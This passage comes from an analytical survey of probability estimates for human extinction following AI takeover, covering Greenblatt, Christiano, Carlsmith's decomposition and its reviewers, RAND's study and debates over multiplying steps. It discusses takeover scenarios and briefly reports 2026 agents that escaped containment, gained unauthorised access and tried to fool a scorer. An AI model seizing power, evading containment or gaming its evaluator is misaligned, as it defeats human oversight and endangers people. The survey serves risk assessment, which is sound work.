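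The struggle for control could kill huge numbers of people, even if killing people was not a goal of the winning AI. Other AI systems might also kill many people in failed attempts to seize power. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody.

Greenblatt also considers that an AI might develop strange preferences about people because they are prominent in its training data. For example, it might want to rewire everyone's brain to approve of it. He counts this as death if it turns someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent. He thinks such preferences are unlikely to last, because an AI that reflected on what it wanted would probably settle on something less specific than what happens to the humans now alive.

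### How little it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt expects survivors mainly because an AI would have to give up very little to keep people alive. He estimates that doing so would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. If the AI could eventually use the resources of a vast number of galaxies, a delay that long would lose it well under a billionth of them. It would lose even less if it kept people in a shelter while it wrecked the rest of the planet. Uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running them as computer programs, might take only a trillionth of its resources.

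An AI would therefore need to care about people only very slightly to leave them alive. Christiano also thinks human survival after a takeover depends mainly on AI systems caring a small amount about humans. Training that failed to prevent a takeover might still give an AI that much concern, which is a partial answer to the default argument.

One reader of Greenblatt's post doubts that an AI that took control would care about people at all. He argues that so much would have to go right for that care to survive superintelligence that developers who managed it would probably have prevented the takeover too. A takeover would indeed be strong evidence that alignment had gone badly. But an AI could want power and still have a mild preference for keeping people alive, as most human conquerors have.

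An AI with no concern for people might still spare them in order to trade. It might one day meet aliens who would offer it something in return for keeping humanity alive, and it would lose that chance if it had killed everyone. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same. An AI unsure whether any of these trading partners exist would have some reason to keep people alive, since extinction is hard to undo.

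This argument is weaker than it first appears because, as one commenter points out, buyers might want different things. Some might want people to live freely, but others might prefer a frozen specimen or a zoo, and an AI could satisfy many buyers by storing scans of people and rebuilding them later. The commenter thinks trade is no more than 50% likely to save people from something like death, and would put the chance below 1% if they were sure this way of thinking about the question was right.

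### Caring slightly and paying slightly

The argument that sparing people would take few resources also assumes that an AI which cares slightly about people would spend a slight share of its resources on them. Another commenter calls this a fallacy, because someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 spends his whole fruit budget on peaches rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI might like having people around but always find something it would rather do with the matter and energy they need. Even a tiny share of its resources could be an enormous amount, since a billionth of everything it could reach might be a whole galaxy.

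Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of caring, which makes an agent willing to give up a small share of what it has, however rich it becomes. He says that even people with fairly utilitarian views, who judge actions by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter accepts that humans often care in this way but thinks this poorly describes AI systems trained by reinforcement learning.

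Neither of them can settle this, because nobody knows what form an AI's concern for people would take, if it had any. Keeping people alive would take few of an AI's resources, which is a good reason to doubt that a takeover would almost certainly end in extinction. It is a much weaker reason to think people would almost certainly survive, because the AI would need at least a little concern for them, and of the right kind.

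Greenblatt also describes three situations in which even the right kind of concern might not be enough to protect people. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed a large loss. Several AIs might be racing one another, so any that stopped to protect people would fall behind. Or an AI might never get around to protecting them. Greenblatt concedes that human organisations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work, though he thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better.

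### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt originally gave an 85% chance that AI systems in control would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. Together, these estimates imply about a 70% chance that people are protected from the industrial expansion. He then raised this figure because the AI might have a strong motive to protect people or no wish to expand quickly.

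| Cause of death after a takeover | Large share of people die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AI wants to do something to people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | no figure; 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures in the last row assume that industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. Together, the three causes give a slightly under 25% chance of extinction, which he rounds up to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected death toll is 25% plus 0.75 × 35%, or about half of everyone alive.

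The result depends heavily on the 85%, which is a guess. The reader who doubted that an AI would care about people gives no more than a 10–15% chance that it would have even a small motive to spare them, including motives from trade. If we replace the 85% with 15% in Greenblatt's calculation and keep the 20%, the chance that people are protected from the expansion falls from about 70% to 12%, and extinction becomes the likely result of a takeover.

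Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic during the discussion. He put the chance that AI systems would care enough of their own accord at about 35%, and the chance that trade would give them enough reason at about 75%, if they care about acausal trade and nobody offers them more for a different outcome. He also raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25% to about 35%, and put the chance of "something which is effectively like extinction" at about 25%. He doesn't make clear whether this 25% covers every cause or only the expansion. If it covers only the expansion, it replaces his earlier estimate of 15%, and his total for extinction after a takeover would rise to about a third.

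### Christiano's 2023 figures

In 2023 Christiano published estimates to stop people from confusing takeover with death. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI able to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| – by AI systems that people build | 15% |
| – later, by smarter AI that those systems build | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
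| – because of a takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without one, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as creating a lasting dystopia. All these figures allow for people's efforts to reduce the risk. Christiano thought the 15% in the second row would be more like 50% if nobody tried to avoid a takeover. He asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

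He gave numbers close to his 46% and 11% on a podcast that spring. Fortune (2023) quotes him as putting the chance of "doom" soon after human-level AI at up to "50-50", and the chance of a takeover with "many, most humans dead" at 10–20%. The two figures differ because they measure different outcomes.

Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half, so his 20% is not an estimate of extinction. His 11% is an upper limit on his estimate of the risk that a takeover kills everyone within those ten years. That is half of his 22% estimate for a takeover, so his figures imply that at most about half of takeovers would end in extinction within the decade.

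Christiano presumably thought extinction was less likely than that, though he didn't give a figure. In Greenblatt's original estimates, industrial expansion kills everyone in 15 of every 25 cases where it kills a large share of people. Applying that proportion to Christiano's 11% gives 6.6%, or a 30% chance of extinction if an AI takes over. This is only an illustration, but it is close to Greenblatt's own estimate.

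When a reader pressed Christiano on his definitions, he said he had assumed that mass death without a takeover was about as likely as extinction without one. He thought this was "kind of close to true" but wasn't sure. The assumption seems doubtful, because war or terrorism could cause mass death but would have great difficulty killing the last few million people.

### What it would take to kill everyone

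Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined that difficulty for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They did not ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. Vermeer describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

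The team examined three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors.
- **Disease.** The team considered this a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, while a few thousand could eventually restore the species.
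- **Climate change.** Ordinary warming would not kill everyone, because people would move, if necessary to the poles. Industrial gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to get people or machines to produce them on a large scale without anyone stopping it.

The team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, both persuaded people to help it and hid what it was doing, and kept going after society collapsed. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely difficult, but he also says it is "not absurd" to think that AI could one day kill everyone. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not cause humanity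 to lose control.

RAND's findings are reassuring about wars, terrorist attacks and an AI that tries to exterminate people before it has taken control, but much less so about an AI that is already in control. Such an AI would control the necessary physical systems and might no longer need to hide anything or persuade anyone. In reply to the study, Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* similarly argues that killing everyone becomes far easier once an AI is in control, and that the AI would have billions of years to do it.

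The study also leaves out industrial expansion, which Greenblatt considers the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover. An AI that used up the environment could cause extinction without aiming for it, so the first of RAND's four requirements wouldn't apply. Avoiding other people could help isolated communities survive a disease, but it would not help them if the oceans boiled.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also treat extinction as needing its own argument. They distinguish it from the irreversible collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. They list six conditions for an AI to cause such a catastrophe by itself: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence, and weak safeguards beforehand.

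These conditions mostly concern how an AI could get far enough to cause a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki say an argument for extinction must also explain why people fail to intervene, why no group survives or adapts, and why humanity can't recover. They warn that evidence for one step doesn't establish the others, and they don't estimate a probability. Their demand is fair, and the argument from industrial expansion is the best attempt to meet it because it explains why remote groups would die too.

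### Extinction without a takeover

Superintelligence might also lead to extinction while people are still in charge. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends to kill. By "omnicide" they mean the killing of all or almost all humans. They describe five kinds, each with a fictional example:

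- **Nobody intends it.** Robots gain legal rights, dominate the economy and outnumber human voters. Solar panels replace farms because they are more profitable, and most of the remaining people starve.
- **States intend it.** Countries program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically, and a minor border violation escalates into a world war.
- **Institutions intend it.** Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases deadly diseases.
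- **Individuals intend it.** People who want humanity to end rehearse an attack with AI systems in simulated worlds until they expect it to work.
- **An AI intends it.** AI systems seize control with the help of human allies and later exterminate everyone.

A case that fits several categories goes into the earliest one, so every possible omnicide belongs in exactly one of the five. Critch and Tsimerman offer the stories as possibilities and don't estimate how likely any of them is.

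In the three stories where people intend the killing, AI doesn't need to take over, but none clearly ends in extinction. The drone war kills "almost all humans", the company's diseases kill "most humans", and the rehearsed attack kills "most or all". RAND's work suggests that the difference could be important, because enough people could survive to restore the species even if almost all of the eight billion died. These routes therefore add something to the risk of extinction, but probably much less than to the risk of mass death.

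The other two stories make it harder to separate surviving a takeover from going extinct. In the robot economy story, nobody seizes power, but people end up unable to win back control, so this still counts as an AI takeover as defined here. In the last story, the winning AI systems give the survivors a pleasant life at first. After building an economy that no longer needs humans, the systems exterminate them to use living things as fuel and building material. An estimate of how many people would survive the first year of a takeover could therefore greatly overstate how many would survive the next century. Greenblatt allows for this by counting any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years.

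### How far the strict definition lowers the risk

The table shows how the chance of extinction after a takeover changes the overall answer. The middle column assumes a 40% risk of takeover if someone builds superintelligence. The last column gives the takeover risk needed to reach a 20% risk of extinction by this route.

| Chance that a takeover kills everyone | Extinction risk at 40% takeover risk | Takeover risk needed for 20% extinction risk |
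|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 80% |
| 33% | 13% | 60% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 36% | 22% |

Christiano said in 2026 that building AI at full speed has an even chance of leading to takeover. If so, Greenblatt's original estimate of a 25% chance that takeover leads to extinction gives a 12.5% risk of extinction, while a 50% chance gives 25%. Someone can therefore think takeover is as likely as not and still reasonably reject a 20% risk of extinction.

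A 25–50% chance of extinction after a takeover seems reasonable, so the strict definition cuts a takeover estimate by half to three quarters. To go far below 25%, someone has to be fairly confident that AI systems would have the right kind of concern for people or a good enough reason to trade with them, and to go far above 50%, confident that they would have neither. Nobody has good evidence for either belief, though MIRI's researchers would say that an alignment failure bad enough to cause a takeover makes the second much easier to justify.

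Uploading could push an estimate back up if it uses a strict definition of extinction. Greenblatt doesn't count people as dead if they agree to become computer programs, so humanity might not be extinct by his definition if only uploaded people remained. Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*, so by their definition it would be.

Greenblatt doubts that the answer should change what people do. He thinks a takeover would leave any survivors with no power over their future, whether its chance of killing everyone is 10% or 90%. His original estimate also already implies about four billion deaths on average.

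## What total do the separate steps give when multiplied?

Greenblatt's estimates assume a takeover has already happened. To estimate the probability of a takeover or similar catastrophe, several researchers have used decomposition. They split the outcome into steps, estimate how likely each step is if all the earlier ones happen, and multiply the probabilities. Decomposition makes people say which step they doubt.

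### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known decomposition is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimates the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. The paper considers AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Such a system could fall well short of superintelligence, because it might be worse than humans at many other things.

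| Step by 2070, if the earlier ones happen | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Nearly all humans permanently lose power to such systems | 40% | 5.4% |
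| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is about 5%. Carlsmith gave his lowest probabilities, 40% each, to alignment difficulty and the loss of human power. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. He was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually encounters, since developers might make a lot of progress by training strongly against any power-seeking they can see. On the loss of power, he thought people might well get the problem under control once damage reached $1 trillion, which is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

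In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to over 10%, without publishing new probabilities for the steps. He never put much weight on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worried that the scenario was the kind of very specific story about the future that usually turns out wrong, and that most people he discussed it with already shared his concern about AI risk.

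The 5% is an overall risk with a deadline. The first two steps concern whether anyone would have the means and the motive to build such systems, so leaving them out gives roughly the risk if people do build them:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099, or about 10%

His later figure implies a higher conditional risk, but it isn't clear how much higher. If he still gave the first two steps a 52% chance together, the other four would have to multiply to over 19%. If he had become certain of the first two, the other four would only have to multiply to over 10%. Someone who starts from his 2021 figures could reach a conditional risk of 20% by raising alignment difficulty from 40% to 60% and the loss of human power from 40% to 54%.

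In 2021 Carlsmith wrote that people should be very worried if early AI agents broke out of contained environments, gained unauthorised access to resources or manipulated their rewards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did the first two and spent much of their effort trying to fool an imagined scorer. That is a reason to raise his 40% estimate for alignment difficulty. But he also expected early warnings to make the trillion-dollar failure less likely if people responded well, and these warnings came while the damage was still small.

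### The same steps, very different totals

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review the report, and most of them gave their own probabilities for the six steps. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects these answers and some later ones. The table shows the answers of eight reviewers. Its last column leaves out the first two steps, as in the calculation above.

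| Reviewer | Overall risk by 2070 | Risk if people build such systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| David Wallace | 2% | 21% |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | 8% |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | 28% |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | 23% |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | 51% |
| Nate Soares | over 77% | about 90% |

Wallace's estimate depends heavily on whether we assume that people build such systems. His overall risk is only 2%, because he gave a 10% chance that they would be possible by 2070. If people do build them, his figures imply a risk twice as high as Carlsmith's. This calculation treats the last step as certain because he gave no number for it. Soares used fewer steps, with an 85% chance that such systems become possible, followed by two 95% probabilities.

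An anonymous engineer also gave 2% overall, or 5% if people build such systems. The lowest complete set of answers multiplies to 0.00002%, mainly because that reviewer gave alignment difficulty a 0.1% chance and the loss of human power a 0.5% chance. The highest complete set multiplies to 44%, though that reviewer put the overall risk at 65%. The twelfth reviewer skipped the step on alignment.

Eleven reviewers gave answers that allow the calculation. Three of them put the overall risk at 20% or more, and six put the conditional risk that high. These are risks of existential catastrophe, which need not mean extinction. If a takeover has a 25–50% chance of killing everyone, the conditional risk must be at least 40% to imply a 20% risk of extinction, and only three reviewers put it that high. A foundation chose these eleven people, and they are far too few to show what experts in general believe.

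The totals vary enormously. Comparing the steps shows what the disagreement is about, though not who is right. Garfinkel and Lifland agree fairly closely about incentives, at 80% and 90%, but they give 15% and 75% for alignment difficulty, and 30% and 80% for the loss of human power. Garfinkel suspected that developers could easily select systems that don't seek power, and Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with their critics about the same question.

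The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, about the same steps. Carlsmith gives their results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Their median answers in May 2023 were higher than his for the first three steps, at 80%, 90% and 58%, and much lower for the last three, at 25%, 5% and 40%. The product of all six is 0.2%. When asked directly for the chance that all six steps would happen, they gave a median answer of 1%, five times the product.

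They also gave a 6% chance that out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if people built AGI by 2070. Their answers to Carlsmith's last four steps multiply to 0.3%. The later deadline and the different definitions may explain some of this gap, and the product of a group's median answers may not match the product of any one member's answers. Still, a twentyfold difference suggests that the form of a question can affect the answer as much as what the forecasters know about AI.

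Carlsmith changed his mind only a little, because the forecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him much and he was unsure how far their skill extends to events decades away. He also thought the last step was mostly a question of ethics, on which he had no particular reason to defer to forecasters. Replacing their 40% for that step with his 95% would raise the product only to 0.5%.

### Four ways to survive

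*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts with four ways humanity might survive. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If people do build such AI, they may survive by alignment, meaning the AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity. If alignment fails, they may still survive by oversight, meaning they reliably find and disable any system that would destroy them.

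Humanity needs only one of these protections to work, so the risk is the four chances of failure multiplied together, each given that the earlier protections have failed. Cappelen and colleagues calculate this risk for several imaginary people. The last row of the table ignores both plateaus, so it gives the risk if somebody builds extremely powerful AI.

| Chance that each protection works | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
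|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Overall risk | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |
| Risk if somebody builds it | 1% | 25% | 30% | 72% | 81% |

Two numbers in the text accompanying the paper's calculations are wrong. The paper puts the risk at 24% to 81% for a hesitant pessimist, who gives each protection a 5–25% chance of working, but the lower figure should be 32%. It also says the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times likelier than the pessimist does. The optimist actually thinks destruction is 6,561 times less likely, and survival only about three times likelier.

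Cappelen and colleagues use "destroyed" broadly, to cover extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and AI dominance so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They consider a span of a few thousand years, which makes both plateaus look weak. A ban would have to last that whole time even though every country would gain by breaking it, and a technical barrier that holds for a century may still fall within a few thousand years. They add that millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could threaten humanity even if superintelligence proved impossible. On alignment, they expect powerful AI systems to come into conflict with people over resources and over people's attempts to control them. Oversight would have to become more reliable as the systems became more capable.

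They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", and that anyone who thinks it negligible must be unreasonably confident in the survival stories. If someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity, the other two protections together need at least a 75% chance of working to keep the total risk under 5%.

They are right about the strong optimist, because giving each of four doubtful protections a 90% chance of working would take a great deal of evidence. But a total risk under 5% requires each protection to work only about 53% of the time, which is not an unreasonable thing to believe. Their argument is much stronger for the conditional risk. Once somebody has built extremely powerful AI, only alignment and oversight are left, and each must work about 78% of the time to keep the risk under 5%.

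### What 20% requires

The same total can seem modest or extreme depending on how someone divides it up. The table assumes that each step or protection has the same probability, given the ones before it.

| How the outcome is divided | For a 20% risk | For a 1% risk | Risk if every answer is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster needs all six steps | each step is 76% likely | 46% | 1.6% |
| Disaster needs all four protections to fail | each protection works 33% of the time | 68% | 6.25% |
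| Disaster needs alignment and oversight to fail | each works 55% of the time | 90% | 25% |
| Survival needs six things to go right | each goes right 96% of the time | 99.8% | 98.4% |

The same 20% risk can seem far-fetched or optimistic, depending on which row a reader looks at. It can seem far-fetched in the first row because it takes six events in a row that are each more likely than not, and optimistic in the last row because people have to succeed six times almost without error.

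The last column is more worrying. A person who has no idea about any of the steps and answers 50% every time gets a risk of about 2%, 6%, 25% or 98%, depending on the questions, although she has learned nothing about AI between calculations. She can't use the total as evidence unless she has a reason for each 50%, and she also has to ask which structure of questions matches the world.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares praises the report and agrees with its conclusion, but he thinks it has the wrong structure because survival is what requires many things to go right. Lifland makes a similar complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He would ask how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely, because avoiding one disaster doesn't end the danger.

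Having many developers does lower the chance that every system is safe. If ten companies each have a 95% chance of building a safe system, and their successes are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60%. But one unsafe system doesn't necessarily lead to a catastrophe. People and the nine safe systems might stop it, and only one of those defences would have to work. The real situation probably combines both kinds of step, so multiplying only the things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, or only the things that must go right to prevent one, won't give a reliable total.

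### The 2.6% estimate

Bentham's Bulldog arrives at a much lower number. He gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, and a 30% chance that better methods then fail too. If all that happens, he gives a 40% chance that people don't shut the systems down after a near-miss and an 80% chance that AI is then able to kill or disempower everyone:

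0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or 2.6%

His estimate of the risk if people build superintelligence is slightly higher, at 2.9%. Both figures include disempowerment, so his estimate for extinction alone should be lower. They exclude the risk of people deliberately using AI to kill or disempower everyone, which he puts at about another 8%. He takes the 2.6% seriously, comparing it to the danger of riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old.

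Harms objects that this calculation is an example of the "multiple stage fallacy". The term comes from Yudkowsky's post *The multiple stage fallacy*, which discusses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president, gave each a 50% chance, and concluded that Trump had about a 2% chance of winning. By the time Yudkowsky wrote the post, Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the other two, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's figures.

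Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so one surprise doesn't show that 2% was a bad estimate. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts this but argues that Silver's mistake was in his estimates for the later stages. If Trump had already got through four stages, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chance at the next stage should have been well above 50%.

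Yudkowsky describes three reasons such calculations come out too low. People don't raise their estimates for later steps enough when they imagine the earlier steps happening. They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough steps. And they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog makes all three mistakes.

Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the objection. He says he did assume at each step that the earlier protections had failed, and that even then disaster doesn't seem close to certain. He adds that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses this error too. Someone who finds each of ten steps 90% likely may feel confident that all ten will happen, although the chance of that is only 35%.

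He is right that multiplying isn't a fallacy. If each probability takes the earlier steps into account, the product has to be correct. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) works. Kaufman similarly replied that he had taken the earlier steps into account, had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely, and wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. Harms therefore has to show which of the five numbers is wrong, not just name the fallacy.

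### Steps that fail together

The number most open to challenge is the 30% chance that better alignment methods fail after ordinary training has failed. Bentham's Bulldog is optimistic at this step partly because developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning. But the step only applies if developers have already tried roughly that and failed.

Suppose alignment is easy in 500 of 1,000 possible worlds and hard in the other 500. Suppose also that each of three protections fails 10% of the time in the easy worlds and 70% in the hard ones.

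| Worlds left after each failure | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary training fails | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Better methods fail too | 5 | 245 | 250 |
| Nobody shuts the systems down in time | 0.5 | 171.5 | 172 |

Multiplying the three steps gives a risk of 17.2% (40% × 62.5% × 69%). Ordinary training fails in 40% of all worlds. When it fails, the world is probably one of the hard ones, so better methods fail 62.5% of the time instead of 40%. When those fail too, the chance that nobody shuts the systems down rises from 40% to 69%. Using 40% for all three steps would give only 6.4%, because it ignores that the failures tend to happen in the same worlds.

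People find this adjustment hard even when they know about it. Reaching a late step often means something surprising has happened, and that surprise may change all the later probabilities. A comment on Yudkowsky's post uses cryonics as an example. Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that people would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If they were, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody develops a way to revive people.

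Soares has a similar doubt about two of Carlsmith's steps, because he thinks only a narrow range of abilities would let an AI do enormous damage while people could still correct it. If so, a system that seeks power and does $1 trillion of damage is very likely to go on to take over, and Carlsmith's 40% for that step is too low. Raising it to 80% would double Carlsmith's conditional risk to about 20%.

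The same adjustment raises Bentham's Bulldog's total only from 2.6% to 7.8%. It assumes that better methods fail 60% of the time after ordinary training has failed, and that people then fail to shut the systems down 60% of the time. His total can't exceed 27% while he keeps a 90% chance that people build superintelligence and a 70% chance that ordinary training is enough. So a better treatment of the later steps wouldn't remove his disagreement with Harms, which is mostly about ordinary training.

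Links between steps can also lower the risk. Badly misaligned systems may be more likely to misbehave in public early on, which would make a ban or a shutdown more likely. Cappelen and colleagues describe the reverse, in which oversight that works at first makes a later ban less likely. In their example, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody is frightened enough to halt development, and in 2040 a more powerful AI defeats the safety system and destroys humanity.

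### Missing routes and missing protections

Multiplying the steps gives the probability only of disasters that go through every step. Carlsmith acknowledges this and treats his 5% as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. For example, people might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Lifland estimated 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35–40% for existential catastrophe involving AI by any route.

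Harms lists several routes that the 2.6% estimate leaves out, including people gradually losing power because they can't compete economically with AI, and dangers nobody has thought of. These are fair additions, but most would add more to the risk of existential catastrophe than to the risk of extinction, since people who slowly lose power may still be alive.

The total depends on whether disaster requires every event on the list. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario with four events, which have probabilities of 95%, 80%, 80% and 80%. If all four must happen, the risk is 49%. The paper gives 73%, which is the result if the first two must happen but either of the last two is enough. It describes its inputs as rough guesses loosely based on experts' own estimates, so the scenario shows how the structure changes the total but isn't an independent estimate of the risk.

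People can also overestimate the risk by adding up too many routes. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this error, which is the reverse of the one Yudkowsky complains about. If someone lists ten independent routes to extinction and gives each a 5% chance because 5% sounds cautious, the total is 40%. If the true figure for each is 1%, the total is less than 10%. Harms gives his own example while criticising Bentham's Bulldog. If someone says that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, the risk over the century comes to 63%. He meant it to show that reasonable-sounding numbers at every step can produce an absurd total, and this applies to high totals as well as low ones.

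A list of protections can also make the risk look too high. Someone who finds a serious problem with each of technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight may wrongly conclude that humanity will probably be destroyed, even though each protection still has some chance of working. If each has a 70% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the total risk is 24%. For destruction to be as likely as survival, each chance of failure has to be about 84%.

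Claiming that a protection is hopeless requires as much evidence as claiming that it is nearly certain to work. Soares gives a 95% chance that alignment is too difficult in Carlsmith's sense. He could be right, but the lack of a proven method doesn't by itself justify 95% rather than 60%. The conditional risk is 90% if alignment and oversight each have a 5% chance of working, but it falls to 36% if each has a 40% chance, even though each is still more likely to fail than to work.

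Leaving out a protection makes the calculated risk too high, just as leaving out a route to disaster makes it too low. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that humanity might survive in some way they haven't listed. If one more protection had an even chance of working after alignment and oversight failed, their moderate optimist's conditional risk would fall from 25% to 12.5%. For example, an AI in control might care slightly about people, which could prevent extinction but not takeover.

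## What do simulations, past cases and engineering methods add?

The totals above all come from multiplying a single estimate for each step. But someone who gives alignment a 40% chance of failing is rarely sure of that number, and might find 10% or 80% almost as reasonable. Researchers have tried to improve on single guesses by using ranges, starting from what happened in similar cases, or borrowing the methods engineers use for nuclear reactors.

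### Ranges instead of single guesses

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each step from the range that seems possible, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats the process. After thousands of rounds, the results show how often the risk comes out low, moderate or high.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) applied this method to steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The method came from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to ask why we see no aliens. Bates took the ranges from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation that put the risk of catastrophe from AGI at 15% if someone builds it.

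| Step, if someone builds AGI and the earlier steps happen | All | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look useful | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
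| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer when asked directly for the total | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The third step is there to leave out deliberate misuse, so the totals cover only AI that is out of control.

From the same answers, Bates concluded that the best estimate of the risk is about 1.6%, and that it is more likely than not below 3%. The reason for the low result is that one small number is enough to make a product small, while a large product needs every number to be large. Suppose a disaster needs three steps, and each step is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of happening. There are then eight equally likely worlds:

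| Steps with a 90% chance | Number of worlds | Risk in each |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The average risk across the eight worlds is 12.5%, even though we probably live in one of the seven where it is below 10%. Nearly three quarters of that average comes from the one world where all three steps are likely.

### Which average?

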